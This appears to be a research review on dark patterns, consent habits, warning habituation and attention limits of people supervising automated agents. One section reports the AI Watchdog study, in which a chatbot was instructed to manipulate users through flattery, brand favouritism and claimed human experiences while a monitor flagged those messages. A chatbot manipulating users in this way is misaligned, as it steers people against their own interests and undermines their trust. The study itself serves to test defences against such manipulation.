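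The study is still widely cited despite the criticism. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, found 1,514 citations, 55 of them from 2023 alone, and quotes some that repeat the result without reservation. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Decisions Made on Autopilot?* (2018) draws on the study to advise supervisors to watch for officers' "autopilot" responses. The study is also questionable as evidence for habit, because few people have had strangers ask to jump the queue at a copier often enough to form a habit of saying yes.

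### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

Software users have had plenty of practice at agreeing. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) describe a field experiment that showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a typical consent dialog in 12 versions (2 × 2 × 3). The versions differed in, among other things, how polite the request was and whether the button text made it clear that the decision was voluntary.

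Böhme and Köpsell found that polite wording reduced consent, although social psychologists had found that polite requests get more agreement. Wording that stressed the user's freedom to choose also reduced consent. Their explanation is that politeness made people slightly more willing to agree, but also made the dialog look less like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that people have to accept before installing a program. The more a dialog resembled one of these agreements, the more often people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements have accustomed people to dialogs that stop them from continuing until they agree.

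The study used response time and visits to the online help to distinguish careful answers from "heuristic" ones. A user who answers faster than anyone could read the text can't have weighed it, and one who opens the help page has at least started to. Neither measure shows whether a user who answered without weighing the text did so out of habit or as a shortcut.

Another explanation is that people learned something useful from the wording. An "I accept" button suggests that the program won't run unless they accept, while a polite request implies that they may refuse. Users who glanced at the friendlier dialog could have seen that refusing was safe, and refused. Indifference to privacy is less plausible, since these people had gone out of their way to install a privacy tool.

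### Agreeing to everything

In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people in the United Kingdom for their first impressions of eight news websites, as a cover story for studying their responses to cookie requests. Each site opened with a cookie request. Seven of the requests used one or more of three dark designs: a pre-selected "Agree" option, a blue "Agree" button, and a "Manage options" button in place of "Do Not Agree". The eighth used none. The requests mentioned no benefit from being tracked, so anyone who weighed up the text had a reason to refuse and none to agree.

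Participants agreed 93.8% of the time, and most agreed even on the site with no dark design. Only 4% changed their answer from one site to another, and none of the three designs had a clear effect. In 40.3% of cases, participants said they hadn't read the request at all. They rated how much they had thought about each decision at an average of 21 out of 100, although the slider started at zero, which probably lowered the ratings.

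Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of similar requests, many of which gave no real choice, had conditioned people to agree. If so, the experiment is a weak test of whether dark designs work, because they can't raise a 94% agreement rate by much. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) argues that habit makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of a design's influence in such experiments generally. It also suggests that participants may share data because they trust researchers to protect it. That is less of a concern in this experiment, since the cover story presented the sites as independent.

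In their second experiment, Graßl and colleagues recruited 255 people and reversed the designs to favour privacy, calling the new versions "bright patterns". Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36.1% of participants varied their answers. Pre-selecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by two and a half. The blue button again made no noticeable difference.

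Participants' memory errors suggest that the bright patterns may have redirected habitual clicks without breaking the habit or getting people to think. Participants misremembered 15.3% of their choices in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first. Some may have clicked through as usual, refused because the page had already selected refusal, and later assumed that they had agreed. Part of the difference must arise simply because people who vary their answers have more to remember.

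Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found a similar gap between what people clicked and what they remembered among 150 university students in two countries. A default button led students to consent more often, recall their choice less accurately and regret it more. Regret suggests that a person would have refused if asked plainly, which a fast or forgotten response cannot show.

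Some people always agree for reasons other than habit. In their second experiment, Graßl and colleagues also measured "privacy fatigue", a weariness and cynicism about protecting one's data, and people who scored higher were more likely to agree. Privacy fatigue is closer to resignation than to tiredness from answering too many requests that day.

### Whether one banner affects the next

Graßl and colleagues could only infer that earlier banners had shaped their participants' behaviour. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tried to produce such an effect in one sitting. Working with France's data protection authority, they asked 3,947 people in France to look up product details on three fictitious online shops that participants thought were real. On the first two, each person saw one of six banners. On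 the third, everyone saw the same neutral banner, with identical buttons for accepting and declining. The table gives the share who declined or customised cookies.

| Banner on the first two sites | First site | Third site (neutral banner) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| Option to decline only on a second screen | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | About the same |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
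| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% |
| Buttons that mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |

Bielova and colleagues' experiment had about 657 people per banner, so it could detect effects that Graßl and colleagues' first experiment could not. Hiding the option to decline also increased acceptance here, even though most people accepted anyway. Highlighting "Accept" still had no effect, which Bielova and colleagues attribute to an existing habit of accepting. When they asked people why they had accepted, 50% said they did so out of habit.

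The earlier banners also influenced the third choice. People who had twice seen no visible way to decline then declined the neutral banner about half as often as people who had seen neutral banners throughout. Bielova and colleagues interpret this as a habit strengthened by two exposures, but two clicks in about seven minutes is very little repetition. These participants may have assumed that the third banner worked like the others and not looked for a way to decline. Those who had seen the button "Accept to be tracked" had learned what accepting meant and could apply that knowledge to later banners. They had also spent 5.7 seconds on their first banner, compared with 4.1 seconds for the neutral one, which suggests that some had stopped to read.

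Bielova and colleagues treat the lasting effect as an upper limit, because the third banner came so soon after the others. The effect would probably fade as people returned to ordinary websites. *What is habit and how can it be used* (2024) notes that many behaviour-change programmes succeed only briefly before people go back to their old habits.

The 50% figure also needs caution, because "out of habit" is an easy answer for anyone who can't remember why they clicked, and some of those people may have been resigned. Only 48% of those who accepted were satisfied with their choice, compared with 78% of those who declined. *Cookie Disclaimers* (Berens, Dietmann and colleagues, 2022) analysed written explanations from a German study of 521 people. Some accepted out of habit, but others feared losing access to the website. Still others accepted everything because they had set their browser to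 delete cookies regularly. After that one careful decision, accepting without thought probably does them little harm.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Habituation is easier to observe than habit because researchers can record where people look and how their brains respond. In a 2015 study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people repeated security warnings while scanning their brains with fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of activity. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

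*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, discussed in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Polymorphic Warnings On My Mind*, used scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined but partly recovered between days, and it fell much less when the warning kept changing its appearance. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less, but those who saw varied warnings remained considerably more careful.

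A weaker response in visual areas doesn't mean that a person sees nothing, so Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) went too far in reporting that users "literally stopped perceiving" the warnings. The results do fit habituation, since attention returned after a rest and with a new design, whereas a habit should survive a night's sleep.

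The findings apply less directly to dark patterns. People who don't notice a security warning can carry on into danger, but people who don't notice a cookie banner haven't consented to anything, unless the site treats silence or closing the banner as consent. Varying the messages is also of limited use as a remedy, because a shop that profits from inattention has no reason to do it, unlike a software company that wants people to heed its warnings.

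### More banners, same answers

If repetition weakens scrutiny within days, people who see more banners should answer them differently. Farronato and colleagues tested this during the week of ordinary browsing in their field experiment by randomly assigning participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or at most once every 60 minutes. The group with more frequent banners accepted cookies 0.9 percentage points more often, rejected them 0.5 points less often and closed the banner 0.3 points less often, but none of these differences was significant.

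Farronato and colleagues call the null result precise and say it excludes effects above 7%. Their standard errors imply a slightly wider range for acceptance, from about 6 percentage points lower to 8 points higher. The range for rejection is from 5 points lower to 4 points higher. People rejected cookies on only 14% of baseline banners, so showing banners more often could have cut rejections by a third without the experiment detecting it.

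The experiences of the 10-minute and 60-minute groups also differed less than one might expect from those times. One group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the other on 30%. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be too small, and that comparing 30% with 100% might give a different result.

The null result counts most against fatigue that builds up over hours or days, because the group with more requests should have had more of it. Both groups would already have had any weariness from years of banners, so the result is only weak evidence against that. Habituation also remains possible, because attention in the warning studies recovered only partly overnight. An hour without a banner may have been too short to restore it, leaving both groups equally inattentive.

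The similar behavior in both groups is hardly evidence against habit, because an established response to banners shouldn't depend on whether the last one appeared ten minutes or an hour ago. But it doesn't support habit either, because people who had thought about cookies once and settled on an answer would also behave the same in both groups.

Another result from the experiment is harder to explain by simple habit. When banner designs varied, the share of participants who gave different answers on different sites rose from 30.8% to 68.9%. Most of these people can't have had a fixed habit of agreeing to anything that looked like a cookie request. They may have had a narrower habit of clicking a button in a particular place, which failed when the button moved, or they may have been choosing whatever was easiest each time.

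The rise in closed banners over the week looks more like fatigue. Farronato and colleagues think people were most likely losing interest in the study. When the researchers compared participants with their own earlier behaviour, closing rose by 2.3 points for every ten further sites visited, and the number of days no longer had a significant effect. If seeing more banners had caused the rise, the 10-minute group should have closed them more often, but it didn't.

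### Registration as "normal practice"

Habit is hardest to identify when the familiar response also rests on a reasonable belief. One website that Tang and colleagues built misled visitors into thinking they had to create an account to continue. Only 40% of the participants who did this task alone avoided registering. Participants often accepted registration as "normal practice". One participant, P10, explained, "Some websites require you to create login credentials in order to post." Tang and colleagues treat such reasoning as cognitive inertia, in which people put efficiency and familiarity first.

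What P10 said about websites is true, and concluding from experience that this site probably has the same rule is a shortcut. Registering also involves typing a name, an email address and a password, which leaves time for second thoughts. On the other hand, *Habits*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, says that habitual action can start without intention and finish with minimal conscious control. That is quite possible here if the browser fills in the form. P10 also gave the explanation after finishing the task, and people often find a sensible reason for something they did automatically.

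Some participants may have been resigned to registering. If they disliked it but believed it was compulsory, they could avoid it only by skipping the task. Skipping a task has little consequence in an experiment, but on a real site it would mean not posting the comment or not buying the lamp.

Adding a clear "Continue without an account" button would help separate these cases. People who had registered because of a mistaken belief, or had resigned themselves to registering, would probably use it if they preferred not to give their details. Habitual users might go straight to the form anyway, so even a clear button may not be enough for them unless the page looks different from the ones where they learned to register.

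## Why recognising a trick is often not enough

People who act out of habit or follow a shortcut often don't realise that a page is steering them. Pointing out the trick may not be enough to protect them, because recognition is only one of four steps in deliberately resisting a dark pattern. A person has to notice the element on the page, recognise it as manipulative, want to resist it, and manage to do so. Awareness, which means recognising that a design is manipulative, can also occur with or without avoidance, which means ending up without the outcome the design favours, and people sometimes avoid that outcome without being aware of the manipulation.

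Some people don't notice the trick, like a hurried buyer who never looks at the ticked box on the lamp page. Others read the text and see nothing wrong. For *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed British internet users a settings page that listed the benefits of face recognition and the drawbacks of leaving it off, but none of its risks. One respondent thought the page was "just explaining the benefits". A person may also recognise a design and not want to resist it. A viewer who planned to watch one episode may know why the next one starts by itself, but by then want to see what happens. Other people want to refuse but can't. If a file-sharing site has one "I agree" button for both its terms and its advertising cookies, anyone who needs the file has to accept both.

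People can also avoid a dark pattern without recognising it. A buyer who never insures inexpensive items will untick the protection box without wondering why the shop ticked it. Another may abandon the order because the lamp won't arrive in time.

### Which designs people recognise

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues surveyed 406 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnic origin. They showed each person ten interfaces, nine with dark patterns and one without, for 10 to 40 seconds each, and asked what might influence their behaviour. Afterwards they explained the tricks and asked how strongly people agreed that each design was likely to influence them, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for six of the nine.

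| Design | Fully recognised it | Likely to influence me (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page saying that only two rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode that starts by itself | 49% | 0.72 |
| Account settings with data collection already selected | 38% | 0.00 |
| "Disable account" button, with deletion mentioned only in the text | 16% | 0.36 |
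| One "I agree" button for terms and advertising cookies | 14% | 0.36 |

Most people recognised both the hotel message and the shaming button, but they expected only the hotel message to work on them. That is reasonable, because a traveller who knows why the message is there still doesn't know whether it is true, and if only two rooms are left, hurrying may be sensible. People can ignore the button's insult about their clothes without finding out anything more.

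People who recognised more of the designs thought themselves slightly less likely to be influenced. Their total score for expected influence, which could range from −18 to 18, was 0.58 points lower for each additional design they recognised, a difference of about five points between recognising none and recognising all nine. Younger people recognised more designs than the oldest group but didn't expect to be influenced any less.

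At the start of their survey, Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also asked people whether design could influence their own choices. Agreeing generally made no difference to how susceptible people later thought they were, except that those who agreed most strongly expected to be influenced more. The researchers conclude that raising awareness isn't enough to protect people. But people who agree that design influences them are partly admitting that they are easily influenced, which is different from knowing how the tricks work. The survey also relied on people's predictions about themselves, made just after the researchers had explained everything. People would probably recognise fewer tricks in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to look.

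Respondents worried much more about the effect of dark patterns on other people than on themselves. One wasn't concerned because "I know myself well enough to question things". Someone who believes that dark patterns catch only the elderly or the inexperienced has little reason to check a payment page carefully.

### What makes people suspicious

Dang, Havinen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Process Model of Consumer Responses to Deceptive Patterns in E-Commerce*, suggest that recognising a trick usually starts with a violated expectation. In their Dual Process Deceptive Pattern Response Model, people come to a page with expectations from past purchases, familiar brands and what others have told them. Some read carefully from the outset, but many react quickly to colour and layout. If something then clashes with what they expected, they stop reacting and start to think. They may resist, or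 they may give in despite knowing better, which the researchers associate with time pressure and mental load. Either way, the experience changes what they expect next time.

One participant found a red "Back" button confusing because red normally means "cancel". Another wondered about a free trial that had no stated end date. According to the model, people become suspicious later when they trust the brand, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and sooner when the purchase is expensive, such as a flight.

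The evidence comes from interviews with 23 people aged 20 to 40, who looked at screenshots of shopping pages while a device tracked their eyes, and then discussed where they had looked. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what strikes people as odd and to find ideas worth testing. They can't establish how often a clash leads to reflection, or how often reflection leads to a refusal, since nobody was buying anything. Testing the model's prediction that each experience strengthens later resistance would require following people over time.

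Dang and colleagues also report that visual and layout elements work mainly through fast, System 1 thinking. But they decided in advance to treat remarks such as "caught my eye" as signs of System 1, so the result partly reflects how they sorted the remarks.

The survey gives the model some support from a different kind of evidence. Few people recognised pre-selected options and forced consent, and Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues suggest this was because people had grown used to them. This fits the model, since a design that looks normal doesn't violate expectations. But most people recognised scarcity messages such as "only two rooms left", which are also very familiar. These messages have to be noticed to have any effect, unlike a pre-ticked box, which works best when people overlook it.

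### When people are trying to protect themselves

Sceptics of regulation argue that people who care about their privacy can and will protect themselves, so rules against dark patterns are unnecessary. On this view, those who give in don't mind very much. The cookie experiment makes this argument somewhat plausible, because a single extra click was enough to prevent most rejections.

Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested this argument in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025). They built a realistic video-streaming site with real film titles and artwork, and asked people to sign up as testers. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, a representative sample of more than 1,700 US adults took part. *Designed to Deceive*, from the university's Department of Computer Science, gives the number as over 1,500.

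Signing up involved six privacy choices, including whether to allow cookies, personalised advertising and the sale of personal information. The researchers told half the participants to make the most protective choice every time, and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some people in each half saw a plain version of the site. Others saw versions that made the protective option less prominent, preselected the less protective one, required extra clicks, used confusing wording, or kept asking people to reconsider after they had refused.

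Having a privacy goal gave people some protection, but the dark patterns still led many of them to give up data. Kugler and colleagues call the patterns "strikingly effective" even against people who understood the goal. The patterns also worked across income, age and education levels.

Participants given a privacy goal already had a reason to resist, so those who ended up with weaker settings had probably missed the option, misunderstood it or given up on reaching it. A researcher's instruction may motivate people less than a real fear, such as that of an abusive former partner finding their address. But the instruction also made privacy the purpose of the exercise, whereas few people sign up for a streaming service mainly to protect their data.

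When participants could see an option to stop the company selling their information, a large majority used it. When dark patterns stood in the way, only "a substantial minority" managed to opt out. Many of those who failed presumably wanted to opt out too, so the result counts against the claim that people don't mind.

People who care about manipulative design might still switch to another service, and an experiment with a single streaming site can't rule that out. People's failure to protect themselves also doesn't prove that rules would work. Strahilevitz has since been studying California's privacy regulations with other researchers, and the University of Chicago Law School reports that the team found the rules to be working, although companies exploit gaps in them and invent new designs.

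### Teaching people to cope

Wanting to resist may not be enough without practice. In *From Awareness to Action*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of teaching 38 people about dark patterns. Half read text and looked at pictures. The other half used DPTrek, a website where they tried to get past a simulated dark pattern and saw the consequences if they failed. They then reflected on the experience, read the same text as the first group, and tried again. After the lesson on each type of dark pattern, both groups faced two new examples.

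The hands-on group succeeded on 85.3% of the new examples. The paper reports 44.2% for the readers, but their scores for the five types average about 50%. The gap was widest for nagging, where the hands-on group succeeded 89.5% of the time and the readers 26.3%. Even the hands-on group succeeded only 63.2% of the time with sneaking, such as a charge that appears late.

Every group was taught, so the nearest substitute for an untaught group is the hands-on group's first attempt, before they had learned anything, when they succeeded 47.4% of the time. The readers did about as well after their lesson, so reading may have taught them very little, although the examples were different.

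Both groups put examples of dark patterns into the right category less than half the time, though the readers did slightly better. People can evidently learn what to do about a trick without learning what experts call it, so a quiz on terminology is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

How well the skill would last is unclear. Ye and colleagues tested people immediately after each lesson, had told them to focus on protecting their information, and recruited 36 of the 38 participants from their own university. They also counted leaving or reporting a site as success, although a person who leaves the lamp shop to avoid the £4.99 charge also goes without the lamp. Several learners found the advice to leave or report a site impractical, one of them because "sometimes you really need to buy something".

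### Tools that mark or alter the page

Software can do some of the work. An earlier paper with the same main title, *From Awareness to Action* (2024) by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, describes Dark Pita, a browser extension that points out dark patterns on popular sites, explains their purpose and offers to change them. On a shopping site, such a tool might hide a countdown clock or add a pause before payment.

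A browser extension that labels a pre-ticked box helps a buyer notice and recognise the trick, but the buyer still has to decide and act. If the extension clears the box instead, the buyer avoids the charge without having to notice anything. Cookie preferences that people set once in the browser work the same way.

Lu and colleagues developed the idea in workshops with 12 people and then had 15 others use the extension for two weeks. Users felt more in control, said they had learned things they could apply elsewhere, and chose different changes depending on what they wanted to do on each site. The study didn't measure whether they made fewer unwanted purchases or disclosures. The extension covered only a small sample of designs, each of which needed a handmade replacement. Ye and colleagues note that such tools haven't spread widely because they take a lot of work to build, are hard to extend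 to many sites and can be unreliable.

### Warnings during a conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured both recognition and behaviour in conversations with a chatbot instead of on a web page. A chatbot can manipulate people by flattering them, favouring a brand, or claiming human experiences to win their trust. The watchdog is a separate program that reads the conversation and appears beside it as a cartoon dog. When it detects a manipulative message, the dog barks, names the suspected trick and asks a question to make the user think again.

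In an experiment with hypotheses registered in advance, 150 Americans in five groups of 30 used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to manipulate them in ten of its 28 messages. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, and after each of the ten they chose whether to follow the chatbot's recommendation.

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged (average) | Recommendations followed |
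|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning they had to answer in writing | 0.7% | 63.0% |

None of the protections significantly improved recognition. Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages, and when participants were asked afterwards how much manipulation had been present, the five groups' average ratings ranged from 3.1 to 3.6 out of 7. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Flagging may also understate what people recognised, because they had little reason to report a message the dog had just warned them about.

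People who received a warning they could dismiss followed the chatbot's recommendations 18 percentage points less often than those without protection. This was the only significant difference between any two groups. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that had worse reviews and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning.

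The compulsory reply did not work best, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected it to, since it forced people to stop and think. But the results don't show that it was worse than the dismissible warning, because chance could explain the difference.

It is also uncertain how much manipulation the warnings prevented. Every group talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so there is no record of what people would have chosen after neutral advice, and some of those who accepted a suggestion after a compliment may have just liked the suggestion. Judging by the error rates, the dog barked at about 13 of the 28 messages in the dismissible-warning group, including four that the researchers hadn't intended to be manipulative. Such frequent barking might make people refuse more suggestions of any kind, but the compliance figures cover only the manipulative messages, so they can't show whether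 people also turned down good advice. The hotel choice is more convincing because one option was worse on facts that people could check, although nobody was actually going to Paris or paying for a room.

### Why interventions fail

These results are more encouraging than the wider record. Schaffner and colleagues reviewed the experiments on dark patterns and found that outside interventions had mostly failed to reduce the patterns' effects. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) is an apparent exception. It tested three interventions against four dark patterns in an imaginary shop and found that they significantly reduced impulse buying, but the purchases were hypothetical.

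Many interventions probably fail because they only help people recognise the trick. A label that reads "this site makes it hard to cancel" doesn't help a subscriber who already knows that and still has to cancel. A scarcity message can still work if the shopper can't check whether it's true. Labels can also fail when the facts are simple. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which marking products as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect of promoting them, and another in which people who correctly recognised that they were being steered still often chose the promoted product.

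People who are looking for tricks can still miss what a page leaves out. The face recognition page contained nothing false, so readers could see what was wrong with it only if they knew which risks it had omitted. Training helps only if the next design resembles the ones people practised on, and companies can change their designs faster than most people will retrain.

Warnings may stop working as people get used to them. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite research that found dark patterns in almost 90% of cookie notices on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. An extension that marked all of them would put a warning on nearly every notice, and people would probably soon ignore the warnings too.

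People also have less attention to give a warning when they are busy with another task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded a warning much less often when its timing interfered less with their main task. They suggest that having to write a reply may have used up attention participants needed to judge the chatbot's message, although they didn't measure attention or mental load.

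## Attention and mental load in people who supervise automation

Researchers have studied attention and mental load for decades in people who supervise machines, mostly pilots and volunteers in flight simulators. A shopper whose agent is buying a lamp has a similar job to a pilot whose autopilot is flying the plane, because both watch a system that usually gets things right and are there for when it doesn't. Tang and colleagues' participants also reported narrowed attention and extra mental load while watching a GUI agent.

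### Attention held too long

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet were so busy diagnosing a landing-gear problem that they missed an audible alert, and the plane crashed into the Everglades. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, cites the crash as an example of tunneling during troubleshooting.

Attentional tunneling means keeping attention on one source, task, diagnosis or goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the expected loss from neglecting everything else. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed the idea, partly in work with Amy Alexander on cockpit displays. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, which aims to detect tunneling in pilots, quotes this definition.

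An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a supervisor is watching the agent fill in a delivery address. If a mistake would cost £30 to put right and has a one in a thousand chance of occurring, another ten seconds of watching for it is worth only 3p. If one payment page in ten carries an unwanted £4.99 charge, ten seconds spent checking for it is worth about 50p. She is tunneling if she keeps watching the address, even if this shop turns out not to add a charge. If she knew that the site never added charges, watching the address would be sensible.

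Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so people may be tempted to judge that attention lasted too long only after someone has missed something. *Task Management in Aviation* (2007) discusses a related kind of circular reasoning, in which researchers say that a display holds attention because it is compelling, but infer that it is compelling from the fact that it holds attention. They can avoid this by naming the compelling features in advance, such as a realistic three-dimensional view, and then testing whether pilots miss more when a display has those features.

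Two simulator studies, by Fischer, Haines and Price in 1980 and by Wickens and Long in 1994, tested head-up displays, which show flight data in the pilot's view of the outside world. Pilots landing with a head-up display took longer to react to an unexpected obstruction on the runway than when they had to look down for the same data. With the head-up display, their eyes were already pointed toward the runway, but that was evidently not enough for them to notice the obstruction quickly.

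Later work tested the "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the route as a path through a realistic landscape. *Executive Control* reports that pilots using it sometimes missed critical events that were visible out the window but not shown on the display. Pilots using conventional two-dimensional instruments did not miss such events.

Concentrating on one task is often right. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens (2004) had 40 instrument-rated pilots fly three curved approaches in a realistic simulator and interrupted them with weather information. The pilots tended to prioritize flying, the more important task. *Executive Control* describes another simulator study, in which the better pilots switched between tasks more quickly and started important ones earlier.

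### Other ways to miss the same charge

Suppose the agent reaches the lamp shop's payment page, where the protection box is ticked, and the supervisor approves the order without noticing the box. If she spent the whole time watching the agent correct a postcode, she was tunneling. But she could also have looked straight at the box and not seen it because she was counting the items in the cart. This is inattentional blindness, which Kennedy (2021) defines as failing to notice a clearly visible but unexpected event when attention is elsewhere.

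Or she may have been answering email because the agent had handled its last twenty orders perfectly. Checking an automated system too little because it has seemed reliable is called automation complacency. If she checked only by reading the agent's message that the order contained "one lamp, no extras", she showed automation bias, which means relying on a system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The lamp may also have been the fortieth item in an hour of office shopping, and she may have watched the whole time but noticed less and less. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

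These explanations can overlap. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists complacency as one of the conditions that produce tunneling, along with fault-finding, head-up displays and compelling three-dimensional displays. The distinctions still matter for choosing a remedy. Putting the price beside the agent's cursor might help a supervisor who is staring at the cursor, but it won't help one who is reading email.

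### Predicting where a supervisor looks

Wickens's SEEV model predicts where people look from four factors: how much an area stands out (salience), how much work it takes to look there (effort), how often something new appears there (expectancy), and how much the information matters (value). In its simple additive form,

*attention to an area = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value*,

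where the small letters are weights that researchers choose or estimate. The table applies this to a supervisor who divides her attention between the agent's moving cursor and a static line of grey print stating the price of protection. The ratings run from 0 to 3, all four weights are 1, and the numbers are invented.

| | Agent's cursor | Small print |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 3 (it moves) | 0 |
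| Effort | 0 (she is already looking at it) | 1 |
| Expectancy | 3 (it changes every few seconds) | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 − 0 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 0 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 3 |

If attention is divided in proportion to the totals, the cursor gets 70% of it and the small print 30%. *Executive Control* treats salience and effort as nuisance factors, because a supervisor with perfect judgement would go by expectancy and value alone. Without them, each area scores 4 and gets half of her attention, so the cursor's increase from 50% to 70% is due entirely to how the screen looks. Some versions of the model multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. Here, that would also give an even split without the nuisance factors, but the cursor would get 75% with them.

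Engineers use the model in practice. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe NASA software that uses the four factors to simulate where an operator looks. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used data from 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events to test a version of the model that predicts what people notice.

Researchers disagree about how much salience affects where people look when they watch a screen for a long time. *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* argues that the effect is limited, because people supervising a familiar scene look mostly where their task requires. *Expectancy or Salience?* repeats John Senders's classic experiments, in which people monitored several moving dials, and suggests that motion plays a key role because people understand it almost instantly. Both may be right about different supervisors. Someone who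 has seen the lamp shop's checkout many times knows where the total appears, while someone on an unfamiliar site has little to guide them except what moves or stands out.

*Expectancy or Salience?* also repeats earlier advice that designers should make important things stand out and group information that people need to use together. The lamp page makes what matters to the buyer hard to notice and separates information the buyer needs to use together.

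### Measuring mental load

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on limited attention and working memory. The most common way to measure it is to ask people. In the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version they also compare these six in 15 pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload, and

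*overall load = sum of (rating × times chosen) ÷ 15*.

The questionnaire is quick, but people usually fill it in after the task, and a supervisor who never noticed the small print may truthfully report that the task was easy. A secondary task measures load during the work. For example, a researcher might ask the supervisor to press a key whenever a tone sounds, and treat slower responses as a sign that she has less capacity to spare. However, listening for the tone adds to the load.

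Automation can reduce mental load. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 young adults do three jobs at once on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four meters for faults, and moving fuel between tanks. For most of them, software took over one job for ten minutes at a time. When it took over the joystick, people monitored the meters more accurately and reacted faster, although the gain in accuracy faded with practice.

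Participants used their spare capacity to do the other two jobs better, but they supervised the software less well. Parasuraman and colleagues had planted occasional small deviations in its performance, and participants reported noticing 50% of them in the joystick task, 40% in the meter task and 25% in the fuel task. Only six people supervised each task, so the percentages are rough.

According to Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resources. Which resources a task needs depends on whether it involves thinking or acting, words or spatial relations, and sight or hearing. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* also distinguishes focal vision, which people need for reading, from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and helps with walking or staying in lane. A person can therefore read while walking along an empty corridor.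 But reading an agent's commentary and reading the small print on the page both require focal vision, so a supervisor has to do one at a time.

Switching between tasks slows people down. *Executive Control* reports that pilots handling two simulated drones lost more than a second when they switched between subtasks. It also says that people under load are more prone to capture errors, in which a familiar sight triggers a habitual response that is wrong for the situation. For example, someone driving to the shops on a Saturday might turn toward the office. A busy supervisor is therefore more likely to fall back on habits she learned from years of clicking through dialogs herself.

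Speech would compete less with reading than visual messages do, and sounds usually draw attention faster. An agent could say aloud, "There is an extra charge of £4.99." This would help only if the agent had recognised that the user might not want the charge.

### Too much load, and too little

The psychologist Nilli Lavie found that different kinds of load have opposite effects on distraction. In her experiments from the 1990s, people searched for a target letter while a distracting letter appeared to one side. The distractor slowed them when the search was easy, but much less when they had to pick the target out of several similar letters. Lavie argues that a demanding display uses up perceptual capacity, leaving none for irrelevant things. Critics reply that the extra letters may simply dilute the distractor's effect.

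People are easier to distract when they are holding other information in working memory. In a 2001 experiment by Lavie and colleagues, people sorted written names into pop stars and politicians while ignoring the faces shown with them. The faces interfered more when people also had to remember a difficult sequence of digits. Lavie suggests this happens because people use working memory to keep track of what is relevant.

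If this holds for web pages, a crowded page could make a supervisor less likely to notice anything she isn't looking for, including a useful warning. Having to remember the budget, the bulb size and the delivery date could make her more likely to notice the shop's countdown clock.

The results are less clear in tasks that resemble real supervision. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, people guided simulated aircraft while listening for an alarm. They missed 28.76% of the alarms when they had few aircraft to guide and 46.21% when they had more. They missed only 2% when listening was their sole task, so they could hear the alarm. Adding aircraft that they only had to monitor, which was meant to raise perceptual load, did not significantly change the miss rate. Lavie's theory might have predicted more misses, but the extra aircraft may not have been demanding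 enough, or a busy screen may interfere less with hearing than with sight.

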